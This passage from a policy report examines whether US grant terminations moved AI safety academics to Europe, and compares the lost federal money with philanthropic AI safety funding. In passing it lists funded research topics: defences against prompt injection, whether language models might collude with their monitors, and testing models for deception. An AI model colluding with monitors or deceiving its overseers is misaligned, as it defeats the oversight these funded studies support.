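| Global Talent Fund (UK) | 60 to 80 people planned | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No list of names found |

France has published the most about where its recruits came from. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) lists eight from Columbia, four from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), two from Stanford, and one each from Berkeley, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton. All of these universities have strong AI departments, but the profile doesn't identify each recipient's subject.

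Digital technology and AI is one of the scheme's seven priority areas. The ministry's earlier *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025) gives each theme's share of the first 33 recruits and describes health research as especially popular. If health had the largest share (37%), digital technology and AI had between one recruit (3%, the smallest share) and seven (21%, the second largest). Some of them may work on digital technology other than AI.

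None of the recruits named in the press works on AI safety. Kenneth Long, the particle physicist mentioned earlier, uses machine learning as a tool. *41 chercheurs américains vont s'installer en France à la suite d'une campagne*, a French news article, names a mathematician, an engineer who works on electric transport, an art historian and an astrophysicist dismissed by NASA. CNRS Chimie's *Choose France for Science* adds a chemist, Damien Guironnet. These are only six of the 46 recruits, so an AI safety researcher could easily be among the other 40. But Inria, France's national institute for computer science and an obvious host for one, is not among the host institutions.

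The European Research Council (ERC) publishes every grant winner's name, host institution and project title, grouped by subject panel. Its *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) has 22 winners in the computer science panel (PE6), and its *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) has 16. About 15 of the 38 project titles concern machine learning, and none mentions alignment or AI safety.

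A few projects come close to AI safety research. Ryan Cotterell at ETH Zurich has a grant to study how transformers, the models behind most chatbots, compute and generalise. Haggai Maron at the Technion in Israel plans to apply deep learning to the weights and internal representations of trained models. Both projects could count as interpretability, and therefore as AI safety in the narrow sense. Two German projects fit the broad sense. Michael Hahn's, at Saarland University, is on reliable reasoning in language models, and Vincent Fortuin's, in Nuremberg, is on AI that stays reliable when it has little data to learn from.

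The ERC lists don't give winners' previous workplaces. Across all subjects, about 4% of the winners in these two rounds were based in the US. If the proportion was the same in computer science, one or two of the 38 winners would have come from the US, and probably no more than one of the 15 in machine learning.

One of them may be Christos Papadimitriou, a computer scientist who won an Advanced Grant to work on algorithmic game theory at a research centre in Athens. The Bodossaki Foundation's *Christos Papadimitriou, Donovan Family Professor of Computer Science, Columbia University* describes him as still teaching at Columbia. He had ties to Athens before the cuts, having co-founded Archimedes, an AI research institute there, in 2022. His project is not AI safety research in either sense.

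Lars Lindemann may be a case of such a move, if AI safety is defined broadly. He was on the faculty at the University of Southern California before he joined ETH Zurich, where he has a Starting Grant from the ERC's panel for systems and communications engineering. He is studying the robustness of autonomous systems that must act at the right place and time, which is close to the work of many researchers in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. He doesn't appear to have publicly explained why he moved, and he may have accepted the post before the cuts. It is also unclear from the project's title how much of the work concerns machine learning.

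His case shows that searching only the computer science panel would miss some safety research. Joshua Dorrington's project at the University of Bergen is another example, funded under the earth science panel. It aims to make AI projections of extreme rainfall trustworthy for conditions not seen before.

The table leaves out the ERC's Starting and Consolidator Grants announced in late 2025. Researchers had applied for them by January 2025, before NSF terminated any grants, so the terminations can't have led them to apply. *ERC Awards 478 Starting Grants* (ELLIS, 2025) reports that 11 members of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, won Starting Grants that September. Most of them were probably already in Europe.

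The MSCA pilot is still recruiting and may bring in AI researchers later. ERA Portal Austria's *EC presents first 16 projects selected under MSCA's 'Choose Europe for Science'* (2026) lists AI and robotics among the pilot's target fields.

### How much does a count of zero mean?

The previous section's generous estimate was that Europe's new programmes had recruited one person for every 800 university researchers in the US. If 200 US university researchers work on AI safety in the narrow sense, which is only a guess, and they left at the average rate, a rough calculation gives an expected 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25, movers.

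If moves are rare and independent, the probability of seeing none is about e^(−m), where m is the expected number of moves and e is about 2.718. For m = 0.25, the probability is 78%. If AI safety researchers were four times as likely to leave as other academics, m would be 1 and the probability of seeing no moves would still be 37%. With 1,000 researchers under the broad definition, moving at the average rate, m would be 1.25 and the probability would be 29%.

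A count of zero therefore can't show that AI safety researchers were less willing to leave than others, but it does make it unlikely that many left through these programmes. If ten of the 200 had gone, at least a few would probably have appeared in the lists or the press.

### Moves outside the schemes

Academics who move abroad usually do so by taking an ordinary job, and no central list records these moves. World Radio Switzerland's *Swiss universities benefit from US brain drain* reports that ETH Zurich and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) announced eight new professors on one day in 2025, six of them from US institutions. Thomas Zurbuchen, a former NASA official now at ETH, said Swiss universities were hiring people they probably couldn't have hired two or three years earlier.

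That suggests the US had become less attractive, but Zurbuchen is describing the employer's experience and doesn't give the six recruits' reasons for moving. Both universities also recruited from the US long before 2025, so the announcement shows an increase only if six out of eight is an unusually high share. One of ETH's recruits from the US is Stephen Quake of Stanford, whom the Swiss government describes as a leader in bioengineering. No AI safety researcher has been identified among the six.

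The clearest example of a new European group in the narrow field is Maksym Andriushchenko's, and he was already in Europe. He joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) says that he completed his doctorate at EPFL in 2024. His career path doesn't suggest a link to the US cuts, although the timing might.

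Two other groups at the institute work on AI safety. Jonas Geiping, who leads one, joined in October 2023, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), so the cuts can't explain his arrival. Sahar Abdelnabi leads the other, which works on safe and steerable AI agents. No evidence has emerged that she came from a US university because of the cuts. Another new group leader, Maximilian Dax, works on machine learning for science and earned his doctorate in Tübingen, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

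Searches elsewhere found moves in other fields. According to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site and therefore a weak source, a biomedical researcher left Cincinnati for a Max Planck institute in Münster, and a geneticist moved from New York to Vienna on an APART-USA fellowship. Sofia University, home of the Bulgarian AI institute INSAIT, hosts Bernhard Häupler's Advanced Grant, but his project is on network optimisation. No AI safety academic is known to have moved from the US to a British university because of the cuts, but nobody keeps a register of such appointments, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none did.

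The best-known AI researcher to choose Europe was Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta. In January 2026 he announced that he would base his new company in Paris. *Yann Le Cun choisit la France* (Méchin, 2026) presents the decision partly as a sign of confidence in European regulation, but does not quote LeCun saying so. He went from one company to another, so his move is not evidence about academic funding.

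People have also moved from Europe to the United States. Geoffrey Irving, a prominent researcher on AI safety in the narrow sense, left the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 for the San Francisco Bay Area. He said he moved for family reasons, and he was not an academic, since the institute is a government body. His case shows that the date and direction of a move are not enough to infer a policy motive.

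Europe can also gain researchers who never move to the US. A doctoral graduate in Zurich who would once have taken a postdoctoral post at Berkeley might now stay, and no list of recruits would include that person. Measuring this would require asking European graduates which jobs they had applied for and turned down.

### Why do so few of those who consider leaving go?

In a March 2025 poll by the journal Nature, 75.3% of the more than 1,600 scientists in the US who answered said they were considering leaving the country. Among doctoral students, the share was about 80%. The 75.3% figure is the most often quoted about a brain drain, but the poll covered all fields and had no separate result for AI safety.

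The respondents were readers who chose to take part. People who are thinking of leaving have more reason to answer, which can greatly inflate the result. If 1,000 of 10,000 readers were considering leaving, and 60% of them answered but only 2% of the other 9,000 did, the poll would receive 600 answers from the first group and 180 from the second. The share considering leaving would appear to be 77%, when it was really 10%. The real response rates are unknown, so the poll shows that at least 1,200 scientists were considering leaving, but not what share of all US scientists were.

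Far fewer researchers move than consider moving. By 19 January 2026, people had created more than 2,000 applications on the Choose France for Science website but submitted only 119, or fewer than 6%. Some of the unsubmitted applications may have been duplicates or created out of curiosity, and applicants also needed a French institution willing to host them and pay half the cost. The jury selected 46 of the submitted applications (39%), so most of the drop came before it judged the applicants' work.

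Academic hiring is slow, even for researchers determined to move. Universities commonly advertise posts in the autumn, interview in winter or spring and expect the new professor to start the following autumn. A researcher who lost a grant in April 2025 had therefore missed most of that year's hiring and might start a European job in autumn 2026 at the earliest. ERC applicants face a similar wait. The deadline for the next Starting Grants was 14 October 2026, and if the ERC keeps to its usual schedule, the winners will learn the result about 11 months later.

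In December 2025 STAT, a health and science news site, reported that it was too early to count researchers' departures. Ifri (2026), a French research institute on international affairs, also considered it premature to speak of a mass brain drain, though it thought the US might become less attractive to researchers for a long time. By June 2026 around 60 researchers had left the US and moved their work to France through Choose France for Science, according to The PIE News (2026). That is more than the 41 announced in February, but far fewer than the 1,200 in Nature's poll.

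Some of the people who do move are going home. Campus France's *Choose France for Science* reports that 13 of the first 46 recruits were French, which partly supports Kieron Flanagan's suspicion about ERC applicants. But 19 were American, the largest group, so the scheme also attracted people without an obvious family reason to choose France.

### What is different about AI?

Researchers in every field have to weigh pay. TribLive quotes an estimate that research scientists in Vienna earn a third less than at US institutions. Antoine Petit, head of France's national research centre, the CNRS, hoped the gap would matter less once people considered cheaper education and health care and more generous benefits, according to TRT World's *EU launching new incentives to lure US researchers*. His argument is more persuasive for a family with children approaching university age than for a single postdoc.

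An AI safety researcher who loses a federal grant can apply to an AI company, often without leaving the country, and most new computing PhDs were already going into industry. A climate scientist in the same position may find few private employers in the field, so a French offer may be the best way to continue the research. A European university trying to hire an AI safety researcher has to compete with company salaries as well as US academic ones. The cuts could therefore push AI researchers out of universities without sending many of them to Europe.

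European money could give a university group more computing power, since newcomers can spend ERC relocation funds on it. The French scheme offers up to €5 million per recruit, half of it from the host institution, according to the ministry's *Choose France for Science* (2026). Either would buy far more computing than a typical NSF grant. But researchers can usually train or examine the most advanced models only inside the companies that build them, and a larger grant in Europe doesn't change that.

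Being near AI companies also matters, particularly for research on AI safety in the narrow sense. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and many safety researchers find collaborators, internships for their students and later jobs through informal contact with the companies' staff. London is the strongest European alternative because Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are there. A researcher whose experiments depend on access to a company's unreleased model loses more by moving to Zurich than one who proves theorems about robot controllers.

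Researchers also have good reasons to move to Europe. A long European grant offers security, and a professor who wants to criticise AI companies may prefer not to work for one. Europe's AI Act, which requires developers to document and assess the risks of some systems, could also increase demand for people who study fairness, robustness and privacy. Researchers who work on AI safety in the broad sense may therefore have more reason to move than those who work on it in the narrow sense. They also depended more on the federal agencies that made the cuts.

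AI safety researchers in the narrow sense faced less pressure to leave, especially at donor-funded centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They also had well-paid alternatives nearby, and European posts were scarce. Together, these three factors are enough to explain why so few moves have appeared, although nobody has surveyed the researchers to find out which matters most.

Posts were scarce. Mehran Mostafavi, a vice-president of Paris-Saclay University, told TribLive that the university could take only 10 or 12 senior American recruits. CNRS AI Rising Talents, a French programme for early-career AI researchers, offered two positions in its fourth round, according to SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Both were open to applicants from any country, including France, and neither was reserved for AI safety.

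## Did philanthropy replace the lost federal money?

In 2025, donors increased their funding for AI safety in the narrow sense by more than universities are likely to have lost through terminated federal grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $111 million more to technical AI safety research that year than in 2024. But it began expanding this funding before the terminations and for other reasons, and the largest grants it has announced since then went to organisations outside universities. There is little sign that anyone replaced the money for research on fairness, misinformation or AI literacy, which belongs to AI safety in the broad sense. Foundations are too small to make up for a large federal cut across science as a whole.

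### What foundations can afford

Foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15%, or $17 billion, of the nearly $115 billion spent on basic and applied research at US universities and research nonprofits in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). Including older gifts that still pay for research, such as university endowments, raises the share to about 21%. If the 85% from other sources fell by a tenth, these nonprofits would have to give 57% more to fill the gap.

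Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". The foundation set aside $55 million in 2025, about a quarter of its science spending that year, for roughly 400 postdoctoral researchers in 25 fields. The University of Washington used its $2.5 million share to pay 16 postdocs for nine months to two years.

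The Simons Foundation is giving research institutions in New York state $45 million to hire 55 junior faculty members, whose salaries it will pay for three years. It wants to get around the hiring freezes at many universities. It is also adding almost $34 million to two existing programmes. The Kavli Foundation is expanding a fellowship scheme from five fellowships to as many as 20. It created the scheme in 2022 for scientists whose work has been disrupted, such as Ukrainians displaced by the war. A smaller funder, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, divided $800,000 among the 11 current and past grantees it judged to be in the most critical need.

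These programmes total about $135 million, excluding the Kavli fellowships, which have no published cost. In August 2025, the grants that NSF had terminated had about $860 million unspent, more than six times as much, and other agencies were also ending grants.

None of these programmes is known to have reached computing. The Simons posts are in mathematics, physics, neuroscience, and ecology and evolution. Moore's 25 fields could include computer science, but Physics Today doesn't list them. Donors looking for the worst gaps also had little reason to start with AI. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation names AI, along with quantum information and critical materials, as one of the few subjects the administration wants to fund. Several smaller foundations have concentrated on subjects the administration has targeted for cuts, such as climate change.

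### What AI safety funders gave

AI safety also has its own specialist donors, and they were expanding quickly. The table covers their main programmes since the start of 2025. Most of the figures come from the funders. The total for Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

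| Programme | Date | Sum | University share | Some university recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical research | Opened February 2025 | $40 million planned; final sum not published | Not published | None identified by name |
| All of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants | 2025 | $157 million, over 200 grants | Not published | University of Texas at Austin |
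| Schmidt Sciences' safety science awards | 2025 | $10 million, 27 grants | Not published, probably high | Ohio State |
| Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI call | Closed May 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project; total not published | Not known | No list of winners found |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK | Opened July 2025 | £27 million, 60 projects | Not published | Stanford, Yale, MIT |

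**Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving.** Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 research areas, most of them about large language models, and offers grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy expected to spend $40 million on these grants within five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy aimed to respond to it within two weeks and to reach a decision within about two months. Most projects would last six months to two years, and new professors could ask for money to start a lab.

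Open Philanthropy's call can't have been a response to NSF's terminations, because it opened about two months before they began. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, as Coefficient Giving notes on a later version of the page. NSF sent its first termination notices three days later, too late for the recipients to apply. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the call was that AI might reach human level within a decade and pursue goals that nobody gave it. The money may still have helped some labs, because a group that applied in March could have lost a federal grant in April and won a private one in May.

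Open Philanthropy never published a total for the call. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the call helped raise the organisation's technical AI safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The call may therefore have awarded well over $40 million. Berger mentions governments' retreat from development aid, but not the cuts to US science, when he explains why Coefficient Giving was finding more to fund across all its causes.

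Funding figures for this field depend heavily on what the funder counts. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, roughly a quarter of Berger's figure for the same year. Transformer, a news outlet that Open Philanthropy funds, presumably used a narrower definition.

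Some of the money reached universities. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin to study questions linking AI safety and the theory of computation (Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory*). It is unclear whether this grant came from the call.

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so a researcher could estimate the university share by adding up those to universities. The total would need some correction, because it would include gifts such as $165,000 for a summer programme on AI at Stanford, which Open Philanthropy listed under building up the field, not research. It would also miss money that reaches professors through other organisations. For example, FAR.AI, a non-profit research lab, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics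 and independent researchers, according to its *Grantmaking* page. One recipient is Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is working on ways to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any human.

Since then, Coefficient Giving has expanded much further, mainly outside universities. Its funding for technical research, security and training new people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

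The largest of these grants, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation outside universities led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. That is almost 15 times what NSF gave to the entire first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), the programme NSF ran with Open Philanthropy. Two other organisations outside universities are also receiving grants. Redwood Research, a technical lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three.

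Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready to use money from the many new donors they expect. They are also looking for founders of new safety projects, especially among people who work at AI companies. They don't mention academics who have lost grants as a priority.

**Schmidt Sciences** makes smaller awards, but they probably go to universities more often. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, it argues that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have too little commercial reason to do the basic science, so it wants to fund academics and nonprofits. Its first 27 projects received an average of about $370,000 each. Judging by their titles, one studies defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack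 an AI system) and another studies privacy when several AI agents work together. A further 20 projects deal with the reasoning a model does before it answers.

At one public university, Ohio State, three professors share a $500,000 Schmidt award for AI safety research, and a fourth has $92,364. The university has also received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, partly for work on whether language models might collude with the systems meant to monitor them. These figures are from *Event Recap* (2026), by TDAI, the university's data analytics institute.

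Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call offers much larger awards, either up to $1 million or from $1 million to $5 million and above, for projects lasting one to three years. The foundation prefers teams from several labs and can provide computing power as well as money. It was due to announce the winners in summer 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation will give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, which would cover only four projects at $5 million each.

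**The Alignment Project** is the only programme in the table that opened in the months just after the terminations. The UK AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 and closed the first round on 10 September, according to the institute's *How to apply*. The project is only partly philanthropic, since its funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments and several AI companies as well as foundations such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million.

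More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, and 60 of them, about 7.5%, won funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one project in which economists at Yale and MIT apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Two more projects involve other Stanford professors, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

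Ganguli was also one of the professors who shared a $16.6 million round of alignment grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, listed in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Donors were paying for alignment research at leading universities well before the cuts, so not every private grant made since 2025 replaces a federal one.

### Gains and losses compared

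By the rough estimate given earlier, the 85 computing grants that NSF terminated in April 2025 had about $16 million left to spend. Universities would have received that amount from Coefficient Giving if they got 14% of its $111 million increase. If NSF had ended about 200 computing grants by December, and their average unspent balance was the same, the loss would be about $38 million, or 34% of the increase.

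Both losses cover all of computing, and probably only a few of the grants funded AI safety in the narrow sense. The narrow field therefore almost certainly gained money overall in 2025. It is less certain that its university groups did, because nobody has published their share of the increase, but they would have needed only a small part of it for a net gain.

The new organisations could also make it harder for those groups to keep people. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for enough money to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. Resolution may well offer a postdoc better pay and more computing power than a university lab would.

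### What a $1 million award pays for

Private grants usually leave more for the lab and less for the university than federal grants of the same size, because they cover less of the university's indirect costs. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs to 10% of the whole award. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call run jointly by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and others, gives the example of a $1 million award, of which the university may take at most $100,000.

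A federal overhead rate is a percentage of direct costs. At 50%, a common rate at large research universities, the lab gets about $667,000 of a $1 million grant ($1 million ÷ 1.5), or somewhat more if some of its spending is exempt from overhead.

| $1 million award | For research | For the university |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant, 50% rate on all direct costs | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| Federal grant, 50% rate, $200,000 of direct costs exempt | $733,000 | $267,000 |
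| Federal grant under the 15% cap that courts blocked | $870,000 | $130,000 |
| Foundation grant, indirect costs at 10% of the total | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The professor with the foundation grant has 35% more to spend than the professor in the first row, but the university is worse off. If 50% reflects the real cost of supporting research, then supporting $900,000 of research costs the university $450,000. The foundation pays $100,000 of that, and the university has to find the other $350,000.

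That probably overstates the problem for an AI safety group. A negotiated rate averages the costs of the whole campus, including chemistry laboratories and animal facilities, while a group that studies language models mostly needs desks and computing. If the group has just lost a federal grant, the university is already paying for its offices, and the foundation's $100,000 is better than nothing.

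But a university can accept such terms more easily when most of its research money comes with a higher rate. If it replaced ten of the federal grants in the first row with ten foundation grants of the same size, its indirect cost payments would fall from $3.3 million to $1 million. A university that relied mainly on foundations would receive an even lower rate than the 15% cap that the courts blocked.

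Private grants also tend to be shorter. An SLES project ran for three or four years, and NSF planned to commit the full sum at the outset. Schmidt Sciences offers up to three years but pays in one-year gifts, and a group can't count on the second or third until the foundation has seen its progress. The foundation will commit several years of money in advance if a university requires that to hire a postdoc. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the Alignment Project usually pays monthly in arrears, once a group has reported on its milestones, so a university has to cover each month's salaries before the money arrives.

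Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who relies mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that renewal is another weakness of philanthropy. He said federal agencies will keep funding good work, while foundations lose interest once an idea is proven and no longer risky. AI safety donors don't entirely fit his description. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley for five years, then renewed its support for five more, longer than most NSF grants. Since April 2025, a full commitment from NSF has also been less of a guarantee than before.

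### Who was left out

Researchers who study fairness, misinformation or AI literacy lost federal grants and had few other sources of funding. The best-documented case is GenderMag, a project on gender bias in software, which had no funding after NSF ended its two grants. Its co-director, Margaret Burnett, described what followed in an interview for *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*.

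NSF's new priorities ruled out another grant for the same work. Private foundations that normally support research on inclusion couldn't help much either, because so many other researchers had lost grants at the same time. The Spencer Foundation, which funds education research, received five times as many proposals as before. With that increase and the same budget, a foundation that had funded one proposal in ten would be able to fund only one in 50.

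Some researchers switched research topics to keep paying their students and publishing. As evidence, *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* cites Google Scholar searches for software engineering publications related to diversity and inclusion. The number fell from about 36,700 in 2024 to about 33,000 in 2025, after three years of growth. This evidence is fairly weak because Google Scholar's counts are approximate and researchers had probably finished many of the 2025 papers before the cuts. The effect of lost grants on publications may take another year or two to appear.

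GenderMag is not AI safety research, but AI fairness researchers would probably apply to some of the same overwhelmed foundations. The specialist AI safety donors offer them little. Open Philanthropy's 21 areas include none on fairness, AI literacy or deepfakes. *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* reproduces the funder's 2026 research agenda, which is organised around misaligned models, reliable tests and the oversight of AI that outperforms people. None of the 47 project titles on the Schmidt Sciences website mentions fairness, deepfakes or AI literacy. One contains the word "misinformation", but the project seems to be about testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, not the kind of research for which some NSF grantees appear to have lost their funding because of that word.

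There are no reports of a foundation replacing Casey Fiesler's grant on AI literacy or the Rochester grant on deepfake detection, but either researcher may have found other money without announcing it.

SLES researchers who work on robots, vehicles or power systems partly match what donors fund. Schmidt Sciences has funded a project on robots that reason in words before they act and one on formally verifying software, so a specialist in control theory or mathematical proof could adapt. A team that wants to prove that a power grid stays stable would have to change its subject more to appeal to donors interested mainly in language models.

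Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas at Austin, has been approaching carmakers, defence companies and foundations while still applying to NSF. Deng (2026) reports in *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* that in August 2026 Stone was still looking for someone to pay for a study of how self-driving cars in one fleet could learn from each other's mistakes, which would be AI safety in the broad sense. Stone leads a large school at a well-known university, so a less prominent researcher would probably find it even harder to get funding.

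Less wealthy universities are at a disadvantage because they have less money of their own to bridge a funding gap, as Harvard did, or to cover the indirect costs that a foundation won't pay. They also have fewer staff to find donors. Ohio State, by contrast, has a senior director for relations with foundations and a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities. Personal contacts can matter too. For example, FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record in the field.

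Open competitions reduce this last problem. Anyone at an eligible institution could apply to the Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about AI safety to apply to its 2025 call. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Morgan State University, a historically Black public university in Baltimore, alongside Caltech and several specialist organisations.

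But some open competitions have since closed. Coefficient Giving ended its call for research on AI governance in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time seeking out projects themselves (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). The UK AI Security Institute had said a second round of the Alignment Project would open in summer 2026. By August, it said a similar programme that year was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

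### Relying on a few donors

The 11 funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $554 million in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million, or 72%. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, probably because the bulletin counts a wider range of grants. If Coefficient Giving had halved its giving, the field would have lost about $200 million, more than the other ten funders gave together.

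The bulletin's estimates for 2026 imply that its share will fall to about 56%, even though its giving will more than double. Most of the change comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The percentages are approximate because the funders give to one another, so some gifts appear twice in the totals.

A research group that relies on few funders is vulnerable if one of them changes its plans. CHAI's last known grant from Open Philanthropy was due to run out around the start of 2026, as the funder was turning towards new and larger organisations. David Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who has funding from Michael Bloomberg, told Physics Today that donors can be "idiosyncratic". Giorgio Gratta, a physicist at Stanford, thought it would be a step backwards to depend on rich people's goodwill, as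 scientists did before the Second World War.

A field with one main donor may also neglect questions that don't interest that donor. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". NSF has its own preferences, but it usually consults several outside experts. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

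Supporters of private funding can point out that this makes it fast. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months. AI models can change a good deal in that time, so a study of a particular model's behaviour may be out of date before the grant arrives.

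They can also argue that specialist donors choose better targets. NSF excluded much of the work on jailbreaks from SLES. Two years later, Open Philanthropy marked jailbreaks as one of its favourite topics. It had begun funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors took the subject seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving says MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Berger chose these examples of early funding himself, so they don't show how often such early grants fail. The jailbreak case is more convincing, because anyone can compare the two calls for proposals.

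A donor's speed and expertise help researchers only if its staff have time to consider their proposals. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff is its main constraint. A grantmaker with little time can commit far more money by investigating one $70 million proposal than one $500,000 request from a professor. This gives the organisation a reason to prefer large recipients, and few university groups could spend such sums.

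The donors' money is also tied to the industry the researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value, and Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce many new donors. If AI companies lost much of their value, several funders might have to cut back at once. A group that takes part of its budget from OpenAI may also hesitate to publish a damaging result about an OpenAI model, even if the company never interferes.

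Having both federal and private funding would protect a group better than relying on either alone. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, independently of the other. A group with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything, while a group that gets half its money from each has only a 1% chance. Its chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, and the average loss is the same, but a lab can often survive losing half its budget. NSF is the obvious second funder for a donor-funded group, but in fiscal year 2026 it made little more than half as many new awards as it used to.
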